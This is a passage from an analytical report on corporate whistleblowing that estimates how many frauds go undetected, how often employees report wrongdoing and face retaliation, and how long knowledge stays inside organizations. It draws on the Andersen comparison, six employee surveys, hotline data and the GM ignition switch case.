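Dyck and colleagues trust the top two rows most, because new auditors are good at finding accounting problems. New auditors are less likely to find something like the price-fixing between the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's, which led to a class action because Sotheby's had not told its investors. Pooling the top two rows gives a detection rate of 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The claim that two out of three corporate frauds go undetected comes from this estimate, which is based mostly on restated accounts. Restatements need not involve any intent to deceive.

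The calculation fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with. If fraud had been 1.5 times as common among them as among other companies, the true detection rate would be 50 percent. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no reliable sign of extra misconduct at Andersen's clients. More of Andersen's clients restated their accounts (16.4 percent against 13.7 percent), but the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the detection rate for restatements rises from 34 percent to about 40 percent.

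The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have worn off and the ratio should have been about 1. The ratio was 1.12 for restatements, which is reassuring, but 0.63 for class actions. With only 53 cases, 0.63 is statistically compatible with 1, but it is also not far from the original 0.47, so the class-action estimate deserves less confidence.

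The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at former Andersen clients is surely too strong, and it inflates the detection rate. If the new auditors and everyone else found only 80 percent of those frauds, the rate would drop from 33 to 27 percent. Companies that had never used Andersen probably also came under closer scrutiny after Enron, which further inflates the estimate for normal times. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper limit, which is fair as long as Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies.

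In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, suggests that roughly 10 percent were committing fraud in any given year. *The Prevalence and Costs of Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Koski and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a statistical model trained on past enforcement cases. The model implies that 22.3 percent of listed companies misrepresent their finances in an average year in ways that regulators could punish. The two studies define misconduct differently and cover different companies, so some gap between their estimates is to be expected. Both imply that much misconduct never comes to light.

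### From 17 percent to 6 percent

If employees expose 17 percent of detected frauds, and a third of all frauds are detected, then employees expose about 6 percent of all frauds. Out of 300 frauds, for example, 100 would be detected, and employees would be the first to expose 17 of them.

Multiplying the one-third detection rate by the employees' 17 percent share assumes that both numbers describe the same frauds, but not that employees and other detectors act independently. The frauds differ somewhat. The 17 percent excludes frauds that management revealed, while the detection rate includes them. Using the employees' 12 percent share of all 216 frauds instead gives 4 percent. The one-third also comes mainly from restated accounts, whereas the 17 percent comes from class actions. Multiplying the 12 percent by the class-action detection rate of 0.47 gives about 6 percent again, because the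 two corrections roughly cancel out. Given the uncertainty in every input, anything from 3 to 8 percent is plausible.

Applying the result to other organizations assumes that they resemble large US companies around the year 2000. Even small US companies may differ from large ones. Dyck and colleagues estimated a class-action detection rate of only 0.29 among firms with less than $750 million in assets, probably because lawyers have less reason to sue a company that cannot pay much.

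Some of the 94 percent of frauds may have had witnesses who spoke up. In many of the hidden cases, employees may have complained to a manager without result or written to a regulator who did nothing. In other cases, like Enron, an employee spoke up, but someone else had already started exposing the fraud.

### Secret tips and frauds that never became public

The table probably credits others with some frauds that employees revealed. Dyck and colleagues credited the media only when a story named no source and mentioned no anonymous one, but a careful reporter might leave out any hint of a source to protect an employee. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* published 10 of the 11 exposures in daily newspapers. The researchers suggest that only such papers may have the credibility to expose a fraud or be able to afford to offend advertisers, but they also say insiders may take their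 secrets to the most prestigious papers.

If employees had secretly prompted half of the 20 media cases, their share would rise from 17 to 24 percent. If they had prompted all 20, their share would be 30 percent, and the 6 percent would become 10. The correction could matter even more for the largest frauds, since the media and employees together account for 40 percent of the total when cases are weighted by size. Employees may also have tipped off regulators, analysts or short sellers, so their true share could exceed 30 percent.

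These records also omit frauds that a company stopped early, perhaps after an employee's warning. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their data greatly understate what internal controls achieve.

Starting from shareholder lawsuits also excludes frauds that never move the share price, because shareholders then have nothing to sue over. It likewise excludes dangerous conduct that harms workers or customers while the company's accounts remain accurate, so the 17 percent is weak evidence about who exposes safety problems.

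## Employee surveys on reporting and retaliation

Researchers have to ask employees how many of them knew about wrongdoing and kept quiet, because records of exposed frauds do not show this. In the larger surveys, between 43 and 79 percent of people who saw wrongdoing say they reported it. In two of those surveys, 46 percent of the people who reported say they faced retaliation.

### Six large surveys

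The polling company Gallup found the lowest reporting rate, as Kemp describes in *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved*. LRN's *Benchmark of Ethical Culture 2024* (2024) reports the highest rate, while Ethisphere's *2024 Ethical Culture Report* (2024) gives one much closer to Gallup's. LRN and Ethisphere both sell help with ethics programmes, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

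The Institute of Business Ethics (IBE) in Britain and the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US non-profit, both survey employees in many countries. ECI published its latest global results in *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023). The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an independent agency that protects the federal civil service from abuses, published its most detailed recent figures in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011).

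| Survey | Who answered | What they were to count, over the past year | Saw it | Reported it | Retaliation among reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp, for Gallup, 2024 | 21,543 US employees | Unethical behaviour by colleagues or a manager, known first-hand | 23% | 43% | – |
| Ethisphere, 2020–24 | Nearly 2 million responses from staff of surveyed organizations | Unethical behaviour or business misconduct at the company | 5% | 50% | – |
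| IBE, 2024 | Over 12,000 workers in 16 countries | Conduct they believed broke the law or the organization's ethical standards | 25% | 64% | 46% |
| MSPB, 2010 | About 42,000 US federal employees | Illegal or wasteful activity, observed personally or through direct evidence | 11% | 65% told someone | 36% of those identified |
| ECI, 2022–23 | 75,495 employees in 42 countries | Any of 26 kinds of misconduct | 65% | 72% | 46% |
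| LRN, 2024 | Over 8,500 full-time employees in 15 countries | Employee misconduct or unethical behaviour | 33% | 79% | – |

The IBE's retaliation figure and the wording of its question come from the IFSC News article *4 in 10 workplace whistleblowers have experienced retaliation* (2024). ECI's percentages are medians across 42 countries.

Newer surveys have produced similar results. Ethisphere (2025) collected 1.2 million responses from 98 companies and again found that half of those who witnessed misconduct did not report it. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, surveyed more than 1,000 Americans for *Trust @Work* (2026). Of these, 22 percent said they had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct at work, close to Gallup's 23 percent.

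### Why reporting rates run from 43 to 79 percent

The share of employees who saw wrongdoing ranges from 5 to 65 percent across surveys, and varies more than the share who reported it. ECI counted anyone who had seen at least one of 26 kinds of misconduct. MSPB told federal staff not to count rumours or newspaper stories. Ethisphere's 5 percent excludes another 9 percent who were unsure or declined to answer, but its headline figure of 15 percent seems to count both groups as witnesses.

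A longer list of misconduct can lower the reporting rate, because it includes minor matters that people don't think are worth reporting. It can also raise the rate, because it gives each person more chances to have reported something. Suppose employees report each kind of misconduct they see 43 percent of the time, as in the Gallup survey, that each decision is independent, and that one report is enough to count someone as a reporter. Then 68 percent of people who saw two kinds would have reported at least one, as would 81 percent of people who saw three. This effect alone could produce the whole range in the table, although it would be weaker if people who keep quiet about one kind are more likely to keep quiet about another, as is probably the case.

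The reporting rates also mainly describe how people respond to everyday misconduct rather than fraud. Kemp's definition of misconduct ranges from disparaging a co-worker to securities fraud. LRN's respondents mostly saw harassment or discrimination, conflicts of interest, and health and safety problems. Among federal staff who had seen wrongdoing, 39 percent said the most serious case was waste caused by a badly managed programme. Only 5 percent named a danger to public health or safety, and 0.2 percent named bribes or kickbacks.

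All six surveys covered the past twelve months, so the recall period explains little of the difference in their results. It matters more in comparisons with surveys that cover a longer period, because people have had more time to see and report wrongdoing, but also to forget minor incidents.

Reporting rates depend heavily on what counts as a report. In both the LRN and Ethisphere surveys, 60 percent of employees who reported told their boss. Lasthuizen writes in *Ethics at Work in Aotearoa* that the IBE counted speaking up to management, to another appropriate person or through any other mechanism. If only calls to the company hotline and messages through its web form counted, the rate would drop to at most 7 percent of witnesses in the LRN survey and 9 percent in the Ethisphere survey, and the large gap between 79 and 50 percent would disappear.

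MSPB used an even looser definition, under which staff could have "reported" an activity to relatives, friends or co-workers. Only 33 percent of witnesses had told their immediate supervisor, and 20 percent had told a higher-level supervisor. Excluding witnesses who told only people without the power to act would put the federal rate between 33 and 65 percent.

The surveys also reached different people. Gallup's sample is nationally representative, while ECI used an online panel of people who work at least 20 hours a week. Ethisphere surveyed staff at organizations that take part in its ethics research, which probably have better compliance departments than most. Reporting rates differ between workplaces. LRN found that 93 percent of witnesses reported misconduct in organizations with a strong ethical culture, compared with 63 percent where the culture was weak. But the same employees rated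 the culture and described their own reporting, so someone whose report went well may have rated the company more kindly afterwards.

### Directors, managers and everyone else

The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 5,464 people in 53 countries and territories between October 2023 and January 2024, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The finding that attracted the most attention was that 43 percent of board members had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the past two years, compared with 19 percent of employees. On their own, these figures could easily give the impression that directors are less willing to speak up.

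However, EY's figures of 43 and 19 percent include people who had not seen misconduct. In EY's *Global Integrity Report 2024* (2024), directors were also far more likely than people at other ranks to have reported misconduct.

| Rank | Respondents | Reported misconduct | Withheld a concern | Reporters for every 100 who withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | 445 | 52% | 43% | 121 |
| Senior management | 1,625 | 39% | 32% | 121 |
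| Other management | 2,134 | 25% | 22% | 112 |
| Other employee | 1,260 | 17% | 19% | 89 |

Directors seem to come across more misconduct, and so they both report more and withhold more. The EY figures don't give a true reporting rate, because the same person may have reported one concern and withheld another, but the ratio of people who reported to people who withheld was higher among directors than among ordinary employees. Gallup found a gap in the same direction, with 55 percent of leaders and managers who knew of unethical behaviour reporting it, compared with 39 percent of other employees. Unlike in the EY survey, people at all levels in the Gallup survey were about equally likely to know of such behaviour.

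EY's *Corporate integrity standards on the up but headwinds remain strong* (2024) describes the 43 percent as concerns that directors did not report "through a whistleblowing channel", so the figure might include concerns they raised at a board meeting. EY also let respondents decide whether they were directors, so a board member of a small family firm counts the same as a director of a multinational.

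Among those who reported misconduct, 65 percent of directors felt pressure not to, compared with 50 percent of ordinary employees. Directors who kept quiet were more likely than employees who did the same to cite loyalty to the organization (30 versus 13 percent) and less likely to say that nobody would act on their concerns (38 versus 46 percent).

Employees' willingness to report also depends on the suspect's rank. In the 2010 MSPB survey, 79 percent of federal employees said they would be likely to blow the whistle on a contractor, but only 62 percent said the same of their own supervisor. Among employees in Ethisphere's survey who witnessed misconduct and did not report it, 34 percent said they held back partly because the wrongdoer was senior.

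### Futility and fear

Employees who kept quiet mostly say they did so because nobody would act on the report or because someone would punish them for it. Futility is at least as common a reason as fear in every survey of people who actually stayed silent. The gap between the two is widest in a survey by the training company TalentLMS, which HRD covers in *Report exposes hidden wave of workplace misconduct and weak accountability*.

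| Survey | Who gave the reason | Nothing would come of it | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp | People who did not report | 22% | 20% |
| IBE | People who did not report | 34% | 34% (risk to job) |
| LRN | People who did not report | 36% | 36% |
| EY | People who withheld a concern | 38% | 35% (risk to career) |
| Ethisphere | People who did not report | 48% | 48% |
| HRD, on TalentLMS | People who did not report | 56% | 36% |
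| Ethisphere | People unwilling to report in future | 34% | 43% |
| MSPB | All federal staff, about a future case | 54% | 37% (suspension, demotion or dismissal) |

Percentages in different rows are hard to compare because the surveys offered different answers. Comparing percentages within a row is more useful, but the result also depends on how many answers the researchers offered for each reason. Ethisphere's silent witnesses could separately select worries about anonymity (34 percent) and about their reputation (25 percent), both closely related to fear. LRN instead split futility into the belief that the company would do nothing (36 percent) and the belief that it would handle the concern badly (30 percent).

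Ethisphere's respondents put more weight on fear when they imagined a future case than when they explained a real one. The figures that Outten & Golden quote from the 2025 edition suggest the same pattern. Fear of retaliation was cited by 59 percent of those who said they would not report, while 52 percent of those who had kept quiet doubted that anything would be done. But different people answered the two questions, and employees who already fear their managers may be the most likely to say they would not report anything.

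MSPB concluded from its 2010 survey that the prospect of action matters more to federal employees than fear of the consequences, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The survey split fear into many separate worries, including dismissal, appraisals, promotion, awards and training, so no single item could capture everyone who was afraid. A second question asked what would encourage people to report, and its published results seem to contain a misprint. MSPB reported that 62 percent considered protection from reprisal important, compared with 90 percent for seeing the problem corrected. But the published answers on reprisal add up to only 77 percent, while those for the other items add up to about 100. The missing answers would fit if the share who called protection "somewhat important" was about 25.6 percent rather than the printed 2.5, which would raise the 62 percent to about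 85. Slightly more people rated protection from reprisal "very important" (59 percent) than gave that rating to correcting the problem (57 percent).

Doubt about having enough proof was the most common worry in the MSPB survey, ahead of futility and fear. Of the federal staff surveyed, 74 percent said it would affect their decision to report, and 58 percent said the same of doubt about whether the matter was serious enough. Researchers who offer respondents only reasons to do with the employer will miss these doubts. When Ethisphere offered a similar reason, 19 percent of silent witnesses said they had not been sure the misconduct was significant enough to report.

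In the LRN survey, only 5 percent of silent witnesses said they had assumed that someone else would report the matter. This is weak evidence against diffusion of responsibility, because employees may not notice its influence on their own behaviour or may not like to admit it.

### Why famous whistleblowers fare worse

The 46 percent in the IBE and ECI surveys is far below the 82 percent of named whistleblowers in the fraud cases who said they were dismissed, forced out or given different duties. Both figures can be right because the surveys and the fraud cases cover different people and different harms.

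Survey respondents decide for themselves what counts as retaliation. In an earlier US survey in the ECI series, the retaliation reported ranged from snubs by colleagues to pay cuts, according to IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012). In 2010, roughly 400 federal employees, or 36 percent of identified reporters, told MSPB that managers had punished or threatened them for a report. Of these, 64 percent said that colleagues or managers had shunned them, and 46 percent said they had been given less desirable or less important duties. Those given such duties were about 17 percent of all identified reporters (0.36 × 0.46), which is a fairer comparison with the 82 percent.

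Survey respondents can perceive retaliation that didn't happen or miss retaliation that did. One employee may blame a bad appraisal on having reported wrongdoing, even though the manager had forgotten the report. Another may never learn that they were denied a promotion because they reported. Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023) quotes MSPB's warning about its own data on these practices: "we cannot use it to state what actually happened".

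ECI's figure also counts people rather than reports, so it includes everyone who suffered retaliation after at least one report. If each report carried a 15 percent risk, a person who made four would have a 48 percent chance of suffering retaliation at least once. An employee with one thing to report could therefore face a risk much lower than 46 percent.

Unlike publicly known whistleblowers, 57 percent of the federal employees who told someone about wrongdoing in 2010 said that nobody had identified them as the source. MSPB asked only identified reporters about the consequences. If the others escaped retaliation, the rate falls from 36 percent of identified reporters to about 15 percent of everyone who told someone (0.425 × 0.36). Leaving out anonymous reporters can also distort trends. In *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), MSPB excluded them because it assumed that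 nothing had happened to them. Their share of all reporters rose from 24 percent in 1980 to 41 percent in 1983. If half of the identified reporters had suffered retaliation in both years, the rate among all reporters would have fallen from 38 to 30 percent without managers treating anyone better.

Famous whistleblowing cases were more serious than the typical case in a survey, threatened more powerful people and ended up outside the organization. Only 0.6 percent of federal employees who witnessed wrongdoing told the news media, which is less than 1 percent of those who told anyone. Even if managers had punished everyone who went to the media, the retaliation rate among all employees who reported wrongdoing would have risen by less than a percentage point.

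Retaliation can also help make a case public. An employee who loses a job after reporting internally has less to lose by calling a journalist, and the retaliation makes a better story. Reports that end well rarely reach the newspapers, but in the IBE survey 71 percent of those who spoke up were satisfied with the outcome. Since 46 percent reported retaliation, at least 17 percent must have been satisfied despite it, if the same people answered both questions.

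Surveys of current staff can understate retaliation because they miss most people who lost their jobs after reporting. MSPB found it odd that 9 percent of the federal employees in its survey who alleged reprisal said they had been fired, since they could only have been in the sample if the government had reinstated or rehired them. General surveys of working people, such as ECI's, can reach people who have since found another job, but not those still out of work.

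Some much lower figures are percentages of all respondents, most of whom had nothing to report. In *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023), MSPB found that 6.5 percent of federal employees had experienced or seen retaliation for whistleblowing in 2021, compared with 14.3 percent in 2016 and 8.1 percent in 2010. EY's 41 percent figure for directors, like MSPB's figures, combines those who faced retaliation with those who only witnessed it.

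### Could retaliation be the main cause of silence?

The 46 percent retaliation rate covers only employees who spoke up, so it does not by itself show that fear keeps others quiet. Those who stayed silent may have worked for harsher managers, or they may have had nothing to fear and thought the matter trivial.

Fear of retaliation would be the main cause of silence if removing it would more than halve the number of silent witnesses. The reasons witnesses gave allow a rough upper estimate of how much silence would fall. In the Gallup survey, 57 percent of witnesses did not report, and 20 percent of those cited fear of retaliation. If all of them had reported without that fear, silence would have fallen by only a fifth, from 57 to 46 percent. On the same assumption, silence in the Ethisphere survey would have fallen by nearly half, from 50 to 26 percent. But respondents could choose several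 reasons. If those who cited fear were as likely as the others to say reporting was futile, and those who cited both would still have kept quiet, silence would have fallen only to about 38 percent.

These upper limits hold only if people know their own motives and are candid about them. An employee who was afraid may prefer to say that the evidence was weak. The unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson describe suggest that others stay silent without ever weighing the risk. Fear and futility also reinforce each other, because employees who see a colleague punished for a report learn both that reporting is dangerous and that management doesn't want to know. Adding the answers about anonymity and reputation in Ethisphere's survey to those about retaliation could well raise the share with some kind of fear above half.

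Surveys have found reporting and retaliation rising together. If retaliation were the main reason people stay silent and nothing else had changed, reporting should have fallen. In the US surveys in the ECI series, retaliation rose from 22 percent in 2013 to 44 percent in *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), while reporting rose from 65 percent in the survey that IR Impact described to a record 69 percent. Federal data showed a similar pattern decades earlier. The Merit Systems Protection Board (1993) found some progress in encouraging employees to report, but also a rise in the share who said they had suffered reprisals.

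Other things changed too. Employees may have become quicker to call a snub retaliation, or companies may have persuaded more people to report without preparing managers to handle the reports. Reporting might have risen further if retaliation had stayed at 22 percent. A national average is also weak evidence of whether the employees who expected retaliation were the ones who kept quiet.

Researchers could learn more by surveying the same employees twice. They would first ask, before the employees had anything to report, how likely retaliation seemed and how likely management was to act. A year later, they would ask what wrongdoing the employees had seen, how serious it was and whom they had told. If people who expected retaliation then reported far less often than colleagues who had seen equally serious wrongdoing and had equal faith in management, fear would be a much stronger candidate for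 explaining their silence. Some doubt would remain, because cautious people may both expect the worst and dislike confrontation. To rule that out, researchers need a natural experiment in which the risk of retaliation changed.

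## How long knowledge stays inside, from hotline records and case timelines

A survey that asks whether witnesses reported wrongdoing counts a report made after five years the same as one made the next morning. The time between a wrongful act and a public response is easier to study as four separate delays:

- from the event until somebody inside the organization knows about it
- from that knowledge to the first report
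- from the first report to external disclosure
- from external disclosure to public action, such as a recall, a fine or a prosecution.

The first delay depends mostly on how visible the wrongdoing is, the second mostly on the witness, the third largely on how managers respond, and the fourth largely on regulators, journalists and courts. An employee who goes straight to a regulator skips the third delay.

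### Eight days from incident to report

The largest collection of dates comes from NAVEX, which sells whistleblowing hotlines and software for handling reports. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations, with about 77 million employees, received in 2025. NAVEX calculates most figures for each organization and then takes the median, so a small organization counts as much as a large one.

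| Measure, 2025 | Median organization |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
| Anonymous reports | 55% |
| Reports that proved at least partly correct | 44% |
| Days from incident to report | 8 |
| Days from report to closing the case | 28 |

The median volume of reports was a record, up from 1.57 per 100 employees in each of the two previous years. The figure depends heavily on what a company records. Organizations that track only the phone line and the web form had a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, while those that also log conversations, emails and letters had 2.36. NAVEX also leaves out organizations with fewer than ten reports in the year, which probably raises the median.

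The eight days are counted from the incident, so they include the time it took someone to notice. For a single event, the witness can't have waited longer than that. For wrongdoing that goes on for years, the starting date is less clear, because an employee who reports a long series of false expense claims may enter the date of the latest one. Some reports also arrive very late, so the typical gap triples to 24 days when NAVEX uses each organization's mean instead of its median.

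Most of these reports have little to do with fraud. Workplace conduct, including harassment, discrimination, incivility and pay, accounted for 48 percent of all reports and slightly more than half at the median organization. Accounting and auditing concerns made up 2.3 percent. They were reported a median of 15 days after the incident, compared with 5 for health and safety concerns. In a tenth of organizations, the median for accounting reports was at least 151 days. Accounting problems can be harder to recognize than an insult from a boss, since a bookkeeper may need months to see that a set of odd payments forms a pattern.

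Only 1.2 percent of reports were about retaliation, although 46 percent of people who reported wrongdoing said in the IBE and ECI surveys that they had suffered it. Employees who have had a bad experience with one report seem reluctant to make another, at least through the same channels. Companies upheld only 16 percent of the retaliation complaints they received.

### Do more reports mean fewer lawsuits?

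A company with many internal reports may have many problems, or it may have employees who trust it to deal with them. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) tested these explanations using NAVEX data on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts involved were lower.

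The difference is modest. In a 2018 version of the study, more active use of the hotline was associated with 3.8 percent fewer lawsuits and 9.1 percent lower settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the two researchers interpret a high volume of reports as a sign that management is trying to address problems early.

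That may be right, but a well-run company might both encourage reports and break fewer laws, even if the reports prevented nothing. Stubben and Welch controlled for related differences between companies, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

Managers who hear about a problem early can fix it, which leaves nothing to disclose, or keep it from getting out, which holds the knowledge inside for longer. Either would reduce lawsuits, so researchers can't tell from counts of fines and lawsuits which one happened.

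The study is also weak evidence about accounting fraud. In 2002 Congress required listed companies to set up these systems because of accounting scandals, but only 0.7 percent of the reports concerned accounting, while 55 percent concerned personnel matters. Accounting reports made up a smaller share of the total after 2010, when a new US law began to pay people who took such information to regulators. Some employees may have gone to regulators instead.

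### Trying again inside

Many employees who get no answer from one manager try another before they consider a regulator. Vandekerckhove and Phillips traced this process in advisers' notes from Public Concern at Work, a British charity with an advice line for whistleblowers. They coded 1,000 cases from 2009 and 2010. In 868 of them, the caller had already raised the concern with someone.

| Attempt | People | To someone inside | To someone outside | To a union |
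|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 89.6% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Second | 484 | 72.3% | 23.8% | 3.9% |
| Third | 142 | 59.9% | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5% |

Of the callers, 52 percent had first gone to their line manager and 22 percent to someone higher up. Line managers were among the least effective recipients. Where the notes recorded a result, only 11 percent of first reports to a line manager had stopped the wrongdoing or started an investigation that the caller trusted. The figure for regulators was 53 percent, although it rests on 19 cases. Regulators also seemed more likely to act when the caller had already tried someone else.

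Advice-line notes over-represent reports that went badly, so these success rates understate how often whistleblowing succeeds in general. The order in which callers tried different people is more reliable. Callers kept looking for someone more independent, and quite a few went back to senior managers a second time, apparently still assuming that those managers meant well.

Vandekerckhove and Phillips counted employees' attempts to report, not the days between them, but NAVEX's figures allow a rough estimate of the time. An employee who made two or three internal reports, and waited the typical 28 days for the company to close each one, would spend two to three months before going outside. Bribery cases took a median of 68 days to close, so the same process would take four to seven months. These waits are probably getting longer, since the typical case took only 21 days to close in 2024.

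Public Concern at Work's *Whistleblowing the inside story*, which covers the same advice-line cases, found that the vast majority of people raise their concern only internally. In Vandekerckhove and Phillips's data, the last known recipient of the concern was a regulator or another independent outside body in only 18 percent of cases.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

People who become famous for whistleblowing follow a different path. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project in Washington and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and most are American. Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 details about each case. They left uncertain details blank, which makes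 many of their percentages minimums.

At least 20 of the 30 whistleblowers (67 percent) first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. They make up 80 percent of the 25 whose delay is known. Most whistleblowers were not junior, and at least a third were executives. At least 90 percent understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing. At least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on a report, and at least 43 percent had feared retaliation.

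Half of the 30 made their first report to someone outside, compared with 8.6 percent of the advice-line callers. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside. Much of the gap arises because people who report only inside their organization rarely become famous. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite Australian research in which 97 percent of public-sector whistleblowing started inside and 90 percent stayed there. The other 10 percent reached an outsider, including the 3 percent that started outside. In a list drawn only from that 10 percent, about 30 percent of cases would have started outside, ten times the share among all cases. Beri and Baker's list also includes two people who never worked for the organization they exposed, and its most common industry is intelligence, where employees may have little confidence in the inside channels.

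Fame probably also explains why only 13 percent of the 30 sought anonymity, whereas more than half of the reports at NAVEX's median organization are anonymous. Beri and Baker suggest this explanation, and also that severe stress may have affected people's judgment.

The wrongdoing was continuing rather than a single event in 80 percent of the cases. Where its end date is known, it lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven. Two cases, of 26 and 38 years, account for nearly half of the total duration, and without them the mean would be about four years. The typical fraud against an employer in the ACFE's files had run for 12 months before anyone detected it. Both the three-year and the 12-month figures start when the wrongdoing began, so neither measures how long a witness kept quiet. If the whistleblowers mostly reported within a year of finding out, much of the three years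 must have passed before they knew or after they had told someone.

The fourth delay has the least systematic evidence. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in the 2024 fiscal year, while critics estimate that only 30 to 50 people sift them. That is about 500 or more a year for each person, so even a good tip can easily wait in a queue.

### The General Motors ignition switch

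General Motors (GM) approved a faulty ignition switch in 2002 and recalled the cars in 2014. The switch slipped too easily out of the "run" position, which could cut the engine of a moving car and disable the front airbags, so they failed to inflate in some crashes. By 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, while IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports at least 124.

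Two investigations established most of the timeline. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) summarizes the first, a criminal case. GM commissioned the second from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whose team interviewed more than 230 people. He presented its main findings to the US Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014).

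| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A prototype fails GM's own specification, and the engineer in charge approves the switch anyway | That engineer and, according to prosecutors, other GM engineers |
| 2004–05 | Cars stall on the road; GM considers repairs, rejects them partly on cost and tells the public the cars are safe | Engineers, customers and journalists know about the stalling |
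| 2006 | The same engineer strengthens the switch but keeps the old part number | The engineer |
| 2007 | Outside investigators connect the switch with airbag failures | The outsiders; GM staff know only that airbags are failing |
| 2011 | GM staff see a pattern and suspect the switch; an outside lawyer warns of punitive damages | Safety staff and lawyers |
| Spring 2012 | GM staff learn that the switch can disable the airbags | Investigating engineers, some supervisors and company lawyers |
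| 2013 | An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer takes switches apart and finds the 2006 change | The expert, then GM's investigators |
| February 2014 | GM informs the regulator and starts the recall | The public |

The first delay ranges from zero to ten years, depending on what counts as knowledge. An engineer knew that the switch was too weak before GM sold any cars with it. Other engineers learned about the stalling within about two years. Nobody at GM established the link to the airbags until 2012, although the first death that investigators attribute to the switch was in July 2005, according to CTV News.

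The second delay also differed from person to person. The engineers who noticed the stalling raised it, and several committees discussed it. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that one committee had members who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that somebody would notice effects on other parts. But the engineers did not realize that turning the key to "accessory" switched off the airbags, so they treated the stalling as an inconvenience and argued about the cost of repairs. A survey would not have counted them as silent witnesses, because they did not think they had witnessed anything dangerous. But the engineer who had changed the switch told GM's safety staff that he had not changed it.

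For most of the decade, the knowledge existed in pieces that nobody put together. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes an outside investigator who examined a fatal crash, found the switch in the wrong position and worked out why the airbags had failed. A copy of the investigator's report was in GM's files in 2007. Better legal protection for whistleblowers would probably have done little at this stage. According to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*, Valukas also found that staff were reluctant to pass problems upward or put safety concerns in writing, which would have made the pieces harder to connect.

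By the spring of 2012, several people at GM, including supervisors and lawyers, knew that the ignition switch could disable the airbags. The law gave GM five days to report a safety defect, but it took about 20 months. Prosecutors found that staff had kept the investigation outside the normal recall process while they worked out how to present the problem. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and had misled consumers.

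The fourth delay was short by comparison. GM recalled about 700,000 cars in the month it informed the regulator, and more than 2 million by March. It settled the criminal case for $900 million in September 2015.

The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* disputes these dates. It argues that stalling is itself a safety defect, and that GM knew this because it had lost a court case over it. On that view, GM had a defect to disclose by 2004 or 2005, and the third delay lasted around nine years instead of 20 months. The Center also says GM had sent the regulator 2,004 claims of death or injury involving the recalled models. If so, part of the evidence had been outside the company for years, and the regulator shares some of the blame for the delay.

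### Secrets with no end date

Researchers can measure how long a secret lasted only if they know when it came out, so their calculations leave out secrets that nobody has exposed.

Known cases can greatly understate how long secrets last. Suppose 1,000 companies start hiding something in the same year, and each secret has a 10 percent chance of exposure each year. After five years, about 410 secrets have come out, and the median exposed secret came out in its third year. It would take nearly seven years for half of all 1,000 to come out. If the yearly chance is only 2 percent, about 96 secrets come out within five years and their median is again in the third year, but it would take about 34 years for half of all the secrets to come out. The median for known cases barely changes because it depends mainly on how long the researchers have been watching.

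The problem is smaller for a list that goes back to the 1970s, like Beri and Baker's, because older secrets have had more time to come out. But if only about a third of corporate frauds are ever exposed, as the Andersen comparison suggests, the typical fraud has no exposure date.

Case files can also overstate delays, because they omit frauds that a company stopped early, including many with the shortest delays. NAVEX's data include these quick fixes but not the witnesses who never reported. At Gallup's reporting rate of 43 percent, the median witness would never report. At LRN's rate of 79 percent, half of all witnesses would have reported once 63 percent of the eventual reporters had, so the median delay among all witnesses would be somewhat longer than the median among those who reported.

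Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They record that each of these patients survived at least until then and include this in the estimate. Researchers on whistleblowing could do the same by asking witnesses when they learned of the wrongdoing and when, if ever, they first reported it. Someone who has known for four years and told nobody would then be recorded as having delayed at least four years.

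## Vignette studies of severity, ambiguity and strength of evidence

An employee who finds a forged safety certificate has both a serious problem and good proof of it. If that employee reports it, researchers can't easily tell whether the seriousness or the proof mattered. They can separate the two by inventing cases that vary one while holding the other constant.

### How a vignette study works

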